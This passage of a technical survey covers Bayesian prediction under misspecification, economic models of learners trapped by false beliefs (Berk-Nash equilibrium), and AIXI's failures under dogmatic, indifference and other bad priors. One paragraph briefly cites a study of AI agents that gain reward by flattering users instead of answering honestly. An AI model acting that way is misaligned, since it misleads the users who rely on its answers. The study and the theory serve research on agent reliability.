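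One of Ryabko's examples resembles the source from Leike's thesis that favours 1s until the first 0 and then becomes a fair coin. Ryabko built one such source for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Each source gives the next symbol of its sequence a probability of 2/3 until the data depart from that sequence, and then behaves like a fair coin. If one of these sources generates the data, the data depart from its sequence early, so a predictor that always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 does well.

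Without that assumption, no predictor can match them all. For any predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a symbol that the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least 1 bit per symbol on this sequence, while the source built around the sequence loses log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits.

The same division appears among more familiar classes. Ryabko showed that a Bayesian mixture can predict any data as well as the best finite-memory source, because a countable list of these sources approximates all the others. No predictor can match the best stationary source on all data, where a stationary source is one whose probabilities don't depend on when observation starts. But there is a predictor whose average error tends to 0 whenever the true source is stationary.

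For some classes of sources, a good predictor exists but no Bayesian mixture over the class is good. Ryabko conjectured this in 2011 and proved it in *Things Bayes can't do* (2016). For these classes, some predictor's average regret against every member tends to 0 on any data, but the regret of every Bayesian mixture over the class grows in proportion to time for some source. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) adds that such a class must be uncountable. In the construction in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, each mixture loses twice as much on some source as the better predictor. In the realizable case, by contrast, if any predictor's average error tends to 0 on every member of a class, some Bayesian mixture over countably many members also achieves this.

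### Few bits, many mistakes

Low log loss does not guarantee few mistakes, even with a countable list of hypotheses and a large weight on the best one. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford studied a predictor that guesses each example's label, 0 or 1, from its features. Each of the predictor's hypotheses is built from a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to every example. To apply Bayes' rule, the predictor assumes that the best classifier is wrong with the same probability on every example.

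In their construction, one good classifier errs on 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones err on, say, 35%. All the bad classifiers are correct on the easy examples, which make up 30% of the data, and guess at random on the hard ones. No hypothesis describes this pattern, so the prior is misspecified.

Out of 1,000 examples, about 700 are hard. A given bad classifier gets all the hard ones right with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, so among roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰ bad classifiers, one probably has a perfect record. If the prior weights fall only slightly faster than 1/k along the list, this classifier's low weight gives it a penalty of about 700 bits. The good classifier makes some errors, and its loss on the labels is about 722 bits. The posterior therefore gives more weight to the bad classifier with the perfect record. On new examples, that classifier errs 35% of the time like the other bad ones,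 but by then another, further down the list, has a perfect record. The predictor keeps making far more mistakes than the good classifier, however much data it sees.

The gap can be arbitrarily close to 16 percentage points, and it remains even if the good classifier starts with almost all the prior weight. The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence also comes from the good classifier, yet the posterior does not concentrate on it as it would if Berk's result applied. Berk's conditions, and later versions of them, exclude classes as rich as this one.

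The log-loss bound still holds, but it limits mistakes only weakly. The predictor's log loss is at least 1 bit on each wrong guess, so its long-run share of mistakes cannot exceed the good classifier's log loss per example. Grünwald and Langford prove this limit, which is 72% if the good classifier errs on 20% of examples and 8% if it errs on 1%.

The result depends on the prior's long tail. If the weights fall like 1/k² instead, the argument no longer produces a gap when the best classifier errs 20% of the time, though it still does when that classifier is nearly perfect. Grünwald and Langford leave open whether the result extends to classifiers with graded outputs, which they concede Bayesians use more often. In their setting, a non-Bayesian rule avoids the problem by picking the classifier with the lowest sum of its observed error rate and a penalty for low prior weight. The rule's error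 rate converges to the best available.

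## From 1974: economists study learners whose choices decide what they see

Grünwald and Langford's predictor makes far too many mistakes, but it still sees the correct label of every example. A shopkeeper sees only how many customers buy at the price she charges, not how many would have bought at another. Economists found that a learner in this position can keep making the wrong choice forever, even when her prior is right. A false model adds another difficulty, because her beliefs affect her choices, and her choices produce the data she uses to judge her beliefs.

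### A seller with two prices

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know the demand for her product. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, he showed that her problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each price is a machine, and offering it to a customer is a pull. A seller who experiments optimally may still end up charging the worse price forever.

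For example, suppose the seller charges 1 and knows that half of her customers buy at that price, so she earns 0.5 per customer. At a price of 2, either 40% would buy, earning her 0.8 per customer, or only 10% would, earning her 0.2. She gives each case a probability of 1/2, which is correct because half of all products like hers fall into each case. She values revenue from the next customer at γ = 0.9 times revenue from the present one.

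At first, trying the higher price costs her nothing on average, so she tries it. Each refusal multiplies the odds on the good case by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and six in a row reduce its weight to 0.081. Even if one more customer could settle the question, another trial would be worthwhile only at a weight above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) = 0.091, the same threshold as for the reversible lever. She therefore goes back to the price of 1. Sales at that price carry no information about the higher one, so her posterior never changes again.

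If the good case is true, six customers in a row refuse with probability 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so the seller ends up on the worse price with at least that probability. This can happen even though her prior is right and no other policy earns more on average under it. More patience lowers the threshold and the risk, but some risk remains for any γ below 1. She may learn even less if her customers understand what she is doing. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers can reject a price to influence the next one, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

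### A false demand curve

Suppose average sales at price p are q = 10 − 2p and the seller has no costs. She believes q = a − p. She is right that demand is linear, but she is certain that raising the price by one unit loses her one sale, when it loses her two. The only parameter she tries to learn is a, and no value of a makes her model true.

Given a belief about a, she expects revenue of p(a − p), which is highest at p = a/2. When she charges p, she sells 10 − 2p on average. To explain these sales she needs a − p = 10 − 2p, which gives a = 10 − p. Her belief and her price are both at rest when

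a = 10 − a/2, so that a = 20/3 ≈ 6.67 and p = 10/3 ≈ 3.33.

At this price she sells 10 − 6.67 = 3.33 units, and her model predicts 6.67 − 3.33 = 3.33. Her revenue is 11.1, but at the best price, 2.5, she would sell 5 units and earn 12.5. She loses 11% of the attainable revenue every period, although her forecast of average sales is exactly right.

She ends up at 3.33 even if she starts at the best price, 2.5. At that price she sells 5, infers that a is 7.5, and raises her price to 3.75. If chance variation in sales is small and she weights all past sales equally, her next prices are 3.44, 3.39 and 3.37, and they keep falling towards 3.33.

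A little more weight on the truth would have saved the lever agent in heaven, but the seller has no true hypothesis to give weight to, so experiments alone do not help her. Suppose she charges 1 in every tenth period as a test. She sells 8 units each time, which she can only interpret as a sign that a is high. Her regular price settles at 9.9/2.9 = 3.41, further from the best price than before. Her forecasts are now visibly wrong at both prices, but no other value of a would improve them overall.

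She would do much better if she also treated the slope as unknown. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, show that a seller who knows only that demand is linear can keep her total revenue loss over T periods to the order of √T, so her average loss per period tends to 0. She has to vary her price enough to measure the slope, because many lines pass through a single point.

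### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The seller's resting point is an instance of a general definition, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, proposed in a working paper and published in 2016. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that an agent takes action x. Write Q(x) for the true distribution of the results of x, and Q_θ(x) for their distribution under hypothesis θ. The misfit of a hypothesis is

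K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) KL(Q(x), Q_θ(x)).

A behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief about θ makes every action that σ uses optimal and gives weight only to the hypotheses with the smallest misfit K(σ, θ). The second condition is Berk's theorem, except that the agent's behaviour now determines which data count. If sales vary around their average with normal noise of variance 1 and the seller always charges p, the misfit of a is (10 − p − a)²/2, which is zero at a = 10 − p, as in the example.

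In a Nash equilibrium, the second condition would require correct beliefs. Self-confirming equilibrium is an intermediate notion that requires beliefs to match everything the agent observes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) contrasts this with Berk-Nash equilibrium, where the misfit must be as small as possible but need not be zero. The seller's beliefs at 3.33 meet both requirements. Other agents in Berk-Nash equilibrium make forecasting errors indefinitely but keep their beliefs because every other hypothesis they consider fits worse.

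Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the players' models. They also prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian players converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it converges.

One of their examples shows that a false model can be harmless. A worker pays a progressive tax, so the rate on his last unit of income exceeds his average rate. If he believes that a single rate applies to all his income, he mistakes his average rate for the marginal rate and works too hard. With a tax of z²/4 on income z and a cost of x²/4 for effort x, where each unit of effort adds one unit of income, he chooses x = 4/3 when 1 would be best. A second worker falsely believes that the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant rate. But chance variation in his income lets him correctly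 estimate the rate on an extra unit near his usual income, so he chooses x = 1. The seller's model did harm because it was wrong about the effect of a small change in price.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the definition to AI agents that can gain reward by flattering the user or by answering honestly. In its model, misspecification shrinks the range of reward probabilities for which honest behaviour is stable. The result depends on a simplified model of how the agent forms beliefs.

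### Prices that never settle

Nyarko had already shown in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) that the behaviour of a seller with a misspecified model need not converge. Esponda and Pouzo, who generalise his setting, give a numerical example that shows why. A seller can charge 2 or 10. At 2 she would sell 34 units on average and earn 68, and at 10 she would sell 2 and earn 20. She believes that average sales at price p are a − bp, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits sales at both prices is 42 − 4p, which she has ruled out.

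If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line is 40 − 3p. It matches her sales of 34 exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price of 10, for revenue of 100. She therefore raises her price to 10, but sells only 2. Every line she allows that fits these sales predicts more revenue at the low price, so she returns to it if such data accumulate. She settles on neither price. The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. Her best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3)p, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at both prices.

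In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) point out that Nyarko's cycle depends on there being only two prices and on the seller caring only about current revenue. They add a third price and let the seller care about future revenue too. The prices, in normalised units, are −1, 0 and 1, and the seller considers two hypotheses. The true profits in the table include a constant shortfall of 0.3 that neither hypothesis allows for.

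| Price | Profit under hypothesis 0 | Profit under hypothesis 1 | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

A seller who is nearly sure of hypothesis 1 charges 1 and expects a profit of 1. Her true profit is −1.3, which is closer to the −3 that hypothesis 0 predicts, so her belief moves towards hypothesis 0. Once she is nearly sure of that, she charges −1, and her belief moves back. A price of 0 would end the cycle because both hypotheses predict the same profit there, so her belief would stop changing.

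Whether she ever does so depends on her patience. Let r be the rate at which she discounts future profit, and σ² the variance of the noise in her profits. If r is above 6/σ², she eventually charges 0 forever. If r is below that, she never charges 0 and her beliefs never converge. She always finds it worthwhile to keep learning, because she expects to earn 1 per unit of time once she knows which hypothesis is true. Her patience lowers her profit from −0.3 to −1.3 per unit of time.

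Patience has the opposite effect on a seller with a correct model. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient agent ends up taking the best action with probability 1 if one of the two hypotheses is true and the best action under each is informative. Rothschild's seller can still fail, because the price of 1 is best in the bad case and the seller learns nothing about the price of 2 by charging it.

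Fudenberg and colleagues argue that even though the seller changes her mind endlessly, as a Bayesian she has no reason to reject her hypotheses, because the noise gives every sequence of profits some probability under them. They accept that a real seller might run a test and drop the model, and suggest that their result could then describe what happens before the test.

Beliefs converge at every discount rate, even for patient agents, if one hypothesis is at least as close to the truth as its rival for every action. A true hypothesis always meets this condition, and a false one can too. The condition fails in the table, where hypothesis 0 is closer at price 1 and hypothesis 1 is closer at price −1. Beliefs can also cycle in agents that don't plan ahead, such as those using Thompson sampling. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (February 2026) traces non-convergence under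 Thompson sampling to the feedback between beliefs, actions and evidence.

### Overconfidence, and learning that lowers output

Even beliefs that converge can leave an agent worse off than if it had learned nothing. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied an agent who overrates his ability and never revises that opinion. His output depends on his action e, his ability, and a fact φ about the world, such as his teammates' talent. He observes his output with some noise and uses Bayes' rule to learn φ.

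In one version, average output is ability + φ − L(e − φ), where L is the loss from an action that does not suit φ. Suppose that his true ability and φ are both 0, that he is certain his ability is 1, and that L is 0.8 times the distance between e and φ. (Heidhues and colleagues require a smooth L, which would round off the corner at zero.)

If he has to keep the correct action, e = 0, his output averages 0. He expected 1, and he explains the difference with a φ of −0.56. This wrong belief does not reduce his output. If he can choose his action, he moves to e = −0.56. His output falls to −0.44, which makes him more pessimistic about φ, so he lowers e further. His estimate of φ settles at −5, where the output he expects, 1 − 5 = −4, matches the output he gets, −0.8 × 5 = −4.

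If the slope of L is k instead of 0.8, the agent's final loss is k/(1 − k) times his overconfidence. At k = 0.9 he loses 9. The more a wrong action lowers output, the further he ends up from the right one, and his loss can be any multiple of his overconfidence. An underconfident agent loses much less. If the slope is 0.8 and he believes that his ability is −1, good results make him too optimistic about φ, but his mistaken action then lowers his output and reduces this optimism. His estimate of φ settles at 0.56, and he loses 0.44. Heidhues and colleagues prove for this version that an underconfident agent's loss never exceeds his underconfidence.

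They also prove that the agent's beliefs converge to the resting point with probability 1 if that point is unique, output meets some regularity conditions, and the agent maximises current output. If output is linear in φ, the result also holds for an agent who plans ahead. In the limit, the noise he infers from his results has exactly the distribution he expects, so comparing the two would not reveal any error in his model.

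Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and φ affect output only through a combination, such as the total talent of a team. The agent then underrates his colleagues by exactly as much as he overrates himself, so he chooses the right effort. The data cannot separate ability from φ, and this helps him, whereas Rothschild's seller suffers from what her data cannot reveal.

Some laboratory evidence also supports the mechanism. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2024) found that overconfident subjects formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about an unknown state, and that letting them experiment was sometimes counterproductive.

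### When beliefs settle

If an agent's prior includes the truth, its beliefs are generally guaranteed to converge, though not necessarily to the truth. A misspecified agent, whose prior excludes the truth, has no such guarantee, so economists have looked for conditions under which its beliefs do converge. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for a class of problems with continuous actions and states in which a single number summarises the agent's beliefs.

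Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that behaviour can settle only at "uniform" Berk-Nash equilibria. Roughly, if several hypotheses fit an action's data equally well, believing any one of them must be enough to justify the action. Otherwise the action does not last, because the agent's belief keeps moving between those hypotheses, as the predictor's did between 0.4 and 0.6 on a fair coin.

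When a learner's beliefs have several stable equilibria, the prior can determine which one they reach, so the weights it puts on false hypotheses can permanently affect an agent. In the model of *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), a society holds a fixed false belief about one quantity and learns about another. Its beliefs converge almost surely to the set of locally stable equilibria. Each of these equilibria has a positive chance of being reached, and that chance approaches 1 as the prior concentrates around it.

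In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) examines what happens when several hypotheses in a continuum fit the data perfectly. In his example, a worker's results, measured in two ways, average zero on both. In her model, these averages are q(c − d) and q(q − c), where q is her ability, c describes her circumstances, and d is a known constant between 0 and 1. The model fits her results perfectly if she has no ability (q = 0, with any c), or if her ability is positive and circumstances cancel it exactly (q = c = d).

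After n observations, the hypotheses that still fit well form a strip along q = 0 with a width of order 1/√n and a patch around the point (d, d) with an area of order 1/n. The odds of the strip over the patch therefore grow roughly as √n under any smooth prior that is positive everywhere. The worker comes to blame her ability alone, although the other explanation fits equally well.

If the agent also acts, the explanation that wins in this way may depend on the action, and believing either explanation may lead the agent to take the action that favours the other. Jin shows that beliefs can then cycle even when the agent's model is correct. This is consistent with the older guarantee, which holds for all truths the prior allows except a set with total prior probability zero. The cycles can occur only for truths in that set, but the actual truth may be one of them.

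## 2000 to 2015: Bayesian agents that stop exploring, fall into traps or obey a dogmatic prior

Jin's cycles cannot occur if the agent's hypotheses form a countable list that includes the truth and every hypothesis has some weight. In 2000, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that extends Solomonoff's predictor from forecasting to acting. Its list contains every environment that a program can compute, so a missing hypothesis cannot explain its failures in a computable world.

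### AIXI

Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment ν on some universal Turing machine. AIXI starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)) on each ν, so an environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of about one in a billion. A different machine gives different weights. AIXI then follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture ξ. A prior is universal if it gives every computable environment a positive weight, and the weights may add up to less than 1.

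AIXI is not computable. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents it and its variants as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms.

AIXI discounts future rewards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, written V(ν, π), is the expected discounted reward from the present history onwards, divided by the largest amount possible. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5, while heaven is worth 1 and hell 0. V*(ν) is the highest value any policy can reach in ν. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the discount weight. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight.

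### What dominance still guarantees

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy π. Together, π and the true environment μ give every finite history h a probability, μ^π(h), and π and ξ give it a probability ξ^π(h). Dominance carries over to these histories:

ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) μ^π(h),

because both sides contain the same probabilities for the agent's own actions. With its policy fixed, the agent is a predictor of its own history, and the theorems about predictors apply. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the distance between the agent's forecast of its whole future and the true probabilities tends to 0. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's estimate of its own value cannot be wrong by more than that distance. Leike concludes that V(ξ, π) − V(μ, π) tends to 0 with probability 1, for every policy π and every μ in the class.

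The guarantee covers only the histories that π produces. If the agent overrates another policy π′ enough to prefer it, it will switch to π′ and discover its error, but if it underrates π′, it never tries it and so never corrects the error. The lever agent in heaven therefore values the risky lever at 0.4 forever, although its true value is 1.

### When a Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem of 2002 gives a condition under which such errors do no lasting harm. Suppose the agent lives for m steps, and let a policy's value be its expected average reward per step over that lifetime. The theorem requires a sequence of policies πₘ, one for each m, whose value approaches the optimum in every environment of the class as m grows. If such a sequence exists, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the optimum in every environment of the class.

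The proof takes one line:

w(μ)[V*(μ) − V(μ, π_ξ)] ≤ Σ w(ν)[V*(ν) − V(ν, π_ξ)] ≤ Σ w(ν)[V*(ν) − V(ν, πₘ)].

The first step adds nonnegative terms. The second step holds because π_ξ has the highest average value under the weights w, so any other policy has at least as large an average shortfall. Every shortfall on the right tends to 0, and w(μ) is a fixed positive number, so the agent's shortfall in the true environment also tends to 0.

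The prior matters much more here than it did for the predictor. If πₘ falls short of the optimum by at most Δ in every environment, the Bayes-optimal agent falls short by at most Δ/w(μ). The predictor's bound contained only the logarithm of 1/w(μ). If Δ is 1/√m, a common rate in bandit problems, and the truth has a weight of 1/2, the agent's shortfall is at most 0.1 after 400 steps. If the truth has a weight of one in a million, the same guarantee takes 100 trillion steps. The agent may do better than its guarantee, but a low weight on the truth can make the guarantee useless in practice.

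One class that meets the condition is ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and "ergodic" roughly means that no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state. A policy can explore such an environment from scratch in a limited number of steps and then use what it has learned. Leike notes that if the agent discounts future reward, its effective horizon must also keep growing, so that exploration takes up a vanishing share of that horizon. With a bounded horizon, the Bayes-optimal agent can fail even in this class. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight the agent gives to all future reward, so expecting zero reward for that long deters it almost as much as expecting zero reward forever.

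Traps make the condition impossible for any agent to meet. In the earlier example, a first move to the left or right leads permanently to heaven or hell, and the directions are swapped between the two environments. An agent that goes left with probability q falls short of the optimum by 1 − q in the environment where heaven is on the left, and by q in the other. At least one of these shortfalls is 1/2 or more, however long the agent lives, so no policies πₘ can meet the condition.

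More doors make the problem worse. If there are ten doors, and ten environments with heaven behind a different door in each, any agent's shortfalls add up to 9, so it falls short by at least 0.9 in at least one environment. All of these environments have short programs. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the self-optimizing theorem therefore does not apply to the class of all computable environments.

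The proof has to count rewards from the start of the agent's life. Another common test, asymptotic optimality, compares the agent's value at each step with the best value still attainable. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis on a software demonstration of these agents, Aslanides (2016) warns that every policy passes this test after falling into a trap, because no other policy could do better from there.

### Good enough

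No agent can do well in both trap environments, so failing in one of them is hardly a fault of Bayesian planning. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, found a failure that other agents can avoid. He proved that AIXI can settle on a suboptimal policy, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any prior fixed in advance.

Leike proves the result with an environment that has two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Exploring at step t starts a detour that gives no reward. The detour lasts until only 1/t of the discounted future remains, and then the agent returns to where it began. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour takes 459 steps if it starts at step 100 and 917 if it starts at step 10,000.

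Suppose AIXI goes on taking detours forever. At the start of each detour, its true value is at most 1/t, which tends to 0. AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so the estimate must also tend to 0 at these moments. But AIXI can always stay. The true environment μ is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every observation, so its posterior weight never falls below w(μ), and AIXI must value staying at w(μ)/2 or more. This contradicts the estimate tending to 0, so AIXI must take its last detour at some step t₀.

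A second environment is identical to the first until t₀, but from then on exploring gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it receives 1/2 per step forever when it could have received 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The second environment is computable, so it has a positive weight in AIXI's prior. A larger weight might make AIXI explore for longer, but that would only postpone t₀, and AIXI would then fail in an environment that changes even later. Every universal prior has some environment of this kind. Such an environment contains no trap, because the better action remains available at every step, and an agent with enough added exploration would find it.

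### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while before it stops. Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors that can keep AIXI from exploring at all and make it follow a policy someone else chose, however poor.

Choose any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. From here on, ν is one particular environment. While the agent's actions agree with π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. At the first action that departs from π, ν pays 0, and it pays 0 at every later step. The new mixture is

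ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Each environment's weight in ξ′ is at least ε/2 times its weight in ξ, or 1/200 of that weight when ε = 0.01. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so ξ′ is badly weighted but not misspecified.

Suppose that the agent has followed π so far and has the history h. On this history ν and ξ agree, so ν(h) = ξ(h), and

ξ′(h) = ½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h) = ½(1 + ε)ξ(h).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is ½ν(h)/ξ′(h) = 1/(1 + ε), and the posterior weight of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). Neither weight depends on h. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of 99.01% whether it has taken one step or a billion.

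The agent now compares its options. If it follows π, both parts of the mixture promise the same value, V(ξ, π). Assume that this exceeds ε. If the agent deviates, it earns 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most

[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

For ε = 0.01, following π is worth more than 0.01 and deviating is worth at most about 0.0099, so the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent takes it and its posterior doesn't change, so it follows π again at the next step for the same reason.

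The same mixture does little harm to a predictor. Since ξ′(x) ≥ (1/200)ξ(x) for all data x, a predictor that uses ξ′ instead of ξ loses at most log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 extra bits in total. If it watches somebody else deviate from π and receive any reward above 0, it rules out ν, and from then on its forecasts are those of ξ. The agent would also rule out ν after one such observation, but it never makes one because it never deviates from π.

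The theorem applies only while the agent expects π to yield a value above ε. Early on, this expectation depends on ξ, and later on what π actually earns, since the agent's estimate of its own value converges to the true value. If the expected value falls below ε, the agent has little to lose and may deviate from π. Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay bounded away from zero. The agent can then pull the same arm of a bandit forever, or repeat a loop in a Markov decision process.

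The most striking case is a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the rest wrong. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow π, so it predicts only a third of the bits correctly, when random guessing would get half of them. But if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it does learn to predict the sequence, because it learns at which steps π will be wrong. π's expected reward at those steps is almost zero, so the agent has nothing to lose by deviating. With a longer horizon, the bits that π gets right keep its expected reward above ε, and the agent keeps following it.

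Leike's thesis gives a second version of the construction, which does not require ξ itself to be in the class of environments. Each environment gets a companion that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it ever deviates. The companion takes a share 1 − ε of the original's weight. While following π, the agent can still learn which environment and companion describe its surroundings, and so come to predict its observations very well. But those observations never distinguish an environment from its companion, so with ε = 0.01 the agent continues to believe, at odds of about 99 to 1, that any deviation would send it to hell forever.

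A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI imitate π almost perfectly, as measured by discounted reward, even in environments where π earns nothing. At a discount of 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 1% of the total. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first 459 steps, and after each of them π has a positive expected value under ξ. Leike and Hutter choose an ε below the smallest of these values, so AIXI follows π throughout those steps. The initial values of AIXI and π therefore differ by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

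### Indifference, and proofs that never come

The indifference prior causes a different failure by making the agent believe that its actions don't affect its rewards. The prior applies to an agent that lives for m steps and, in the simplest case, has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the environment. All keys are equally likely under the prior, so whatever the agent does, each sequence of m actions has the same chance of reaching the environment. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

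This example shows less about the difference between acting and predicting than the dogmatic prior does. The key makes every program m bits longer, so a predictor may lose up to m extra bits. Over a lifetime of m steps, that is one bit per step, the same loss as giving each symbol of binary data a probability of 1/2. The bound on the predictor's loss therefore guarantees nothing useful within the agent's lifetime. With the dogmatic prior, the predictor loses at most 7.6 extra bits, however long it runs.

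Leike adds a third bad prior, for AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it can prove, in a proof of bounded length, that the program does not overstate its own value. Leike constructs a universal machine on which no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent, so AIXItl has no program to run.

### What remains of optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to define an agent's intelligence as its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

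Υ(π) = Σ w(ν)V(ν, π) = V(ξ, π).

AIXI maximises V(ξ, π), so it has the highest possible score by construction, but only if the agent and the test use the same prior. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses ξ. AIXI can also score badly if the agent stays the same and the test's prior changes. If the test puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A suitable test prior can also bring the score of any computable policy, including one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

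Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, but it is trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. If a rival seems to improve on a policy π, the two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then, like the doors to heaven and hell, give a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

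Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice on a predictor, but no counterpart holds for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI need not converge to optimal action.

### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

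Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter say the machines behind their bad priors should be regarded as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some familiar reference machine. This excludes the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, because a program for the reference machine needs m extra bits to run on the indifferent one. But it doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because both translators can be short. With ε = 0.01, a program for the reference machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the translator has to contain a description of π and ε, which can be very short if π is simple. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify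 natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

How much reward a dogmatic prior can make an agent give up depends on the posterior weight p that the agent gives to hell, the environment that punishes it for deviating from π. Suppose that the agent is otherwise right about the world, and that it earns v by following π and could earn u by deviating. It follows π if v > (1 − p)u, that is, if the share of the attainable reward that it gives up, 1 − v/u, is less than p. A weight of 10% on hell can therefore make the agent lose almost 10% of the attainable reward forever, and holding it to a policy that loses 99% takes a weight above 99%. The lever agent stayed with the safe lever, which earned half of the attainable reward, because its weight on hell was 0.6. In this family of priors, a smaller weight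 on hell reduces the most that the agent can lose at each step, but an agent that still follows π does so forever.

This partly supports the objection. On an ordinary machine, the program for a punishing environment has to describe π as well as the world it copies. If describing π takes 20 extra bits, the punishing environment has about a millionth of the original world's weight. By itself, it could keep the agent following π only if π's value is within about a millionth of the best available.

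But the objection does not apply to Orseau's result, which holds for every universal prior, natural or not. It also does not help against an adversary who can choose the environment after seeing the agent. Whatever prior AIXI has, some environment leads to hell after the first action AIXI chooses and to heaven after any other, so such an adversary can make AIXI fail even with a natural prior.

### Dogma in a gridworld

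Nobody can run the agent that the theorems describe, but Aslanides tested small approximations of it in AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. In most of his experiments, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid and looks for a tile that dispenses a reward with probability 0.75 each time. It sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. In the version that Aslanides and colleagues describe, the agent receives 100 for a payout, −1 for stepping onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. At each step, it plans by sampling possible futures, typically 600, and looks six steps ahead.

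Aslanides reports that a dogmatic prior stopped the Bayesian agent from exploring in one demonstration. His other experiments show that a prior can also cause too much exploration. One version of the agent has a prior that assumes the grid contains exactly one dispenser, so it has no reason to search further after finding that dispenser. Another version's prior treats the tiles as independent, so finding a dispenser doesn't change its beliefs about the other tiles. It keeps exploring after it has found the only dispenser, and earns less reward than the first version. The agent looks only six steps ahead and so differs greatly from AIXI, which means these runs illustrate the role of the prior more than they test the theorems.

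### Forcing the agent to learn first

A more practical way to counter the dogmatic prior could be for an operator to control the agent for a while before letting it choose for itself. If the operator makes the agent deviate from π and any reward above 0 follows, the posterior weight of ν drops to zero, which leaves the agent with ξ.

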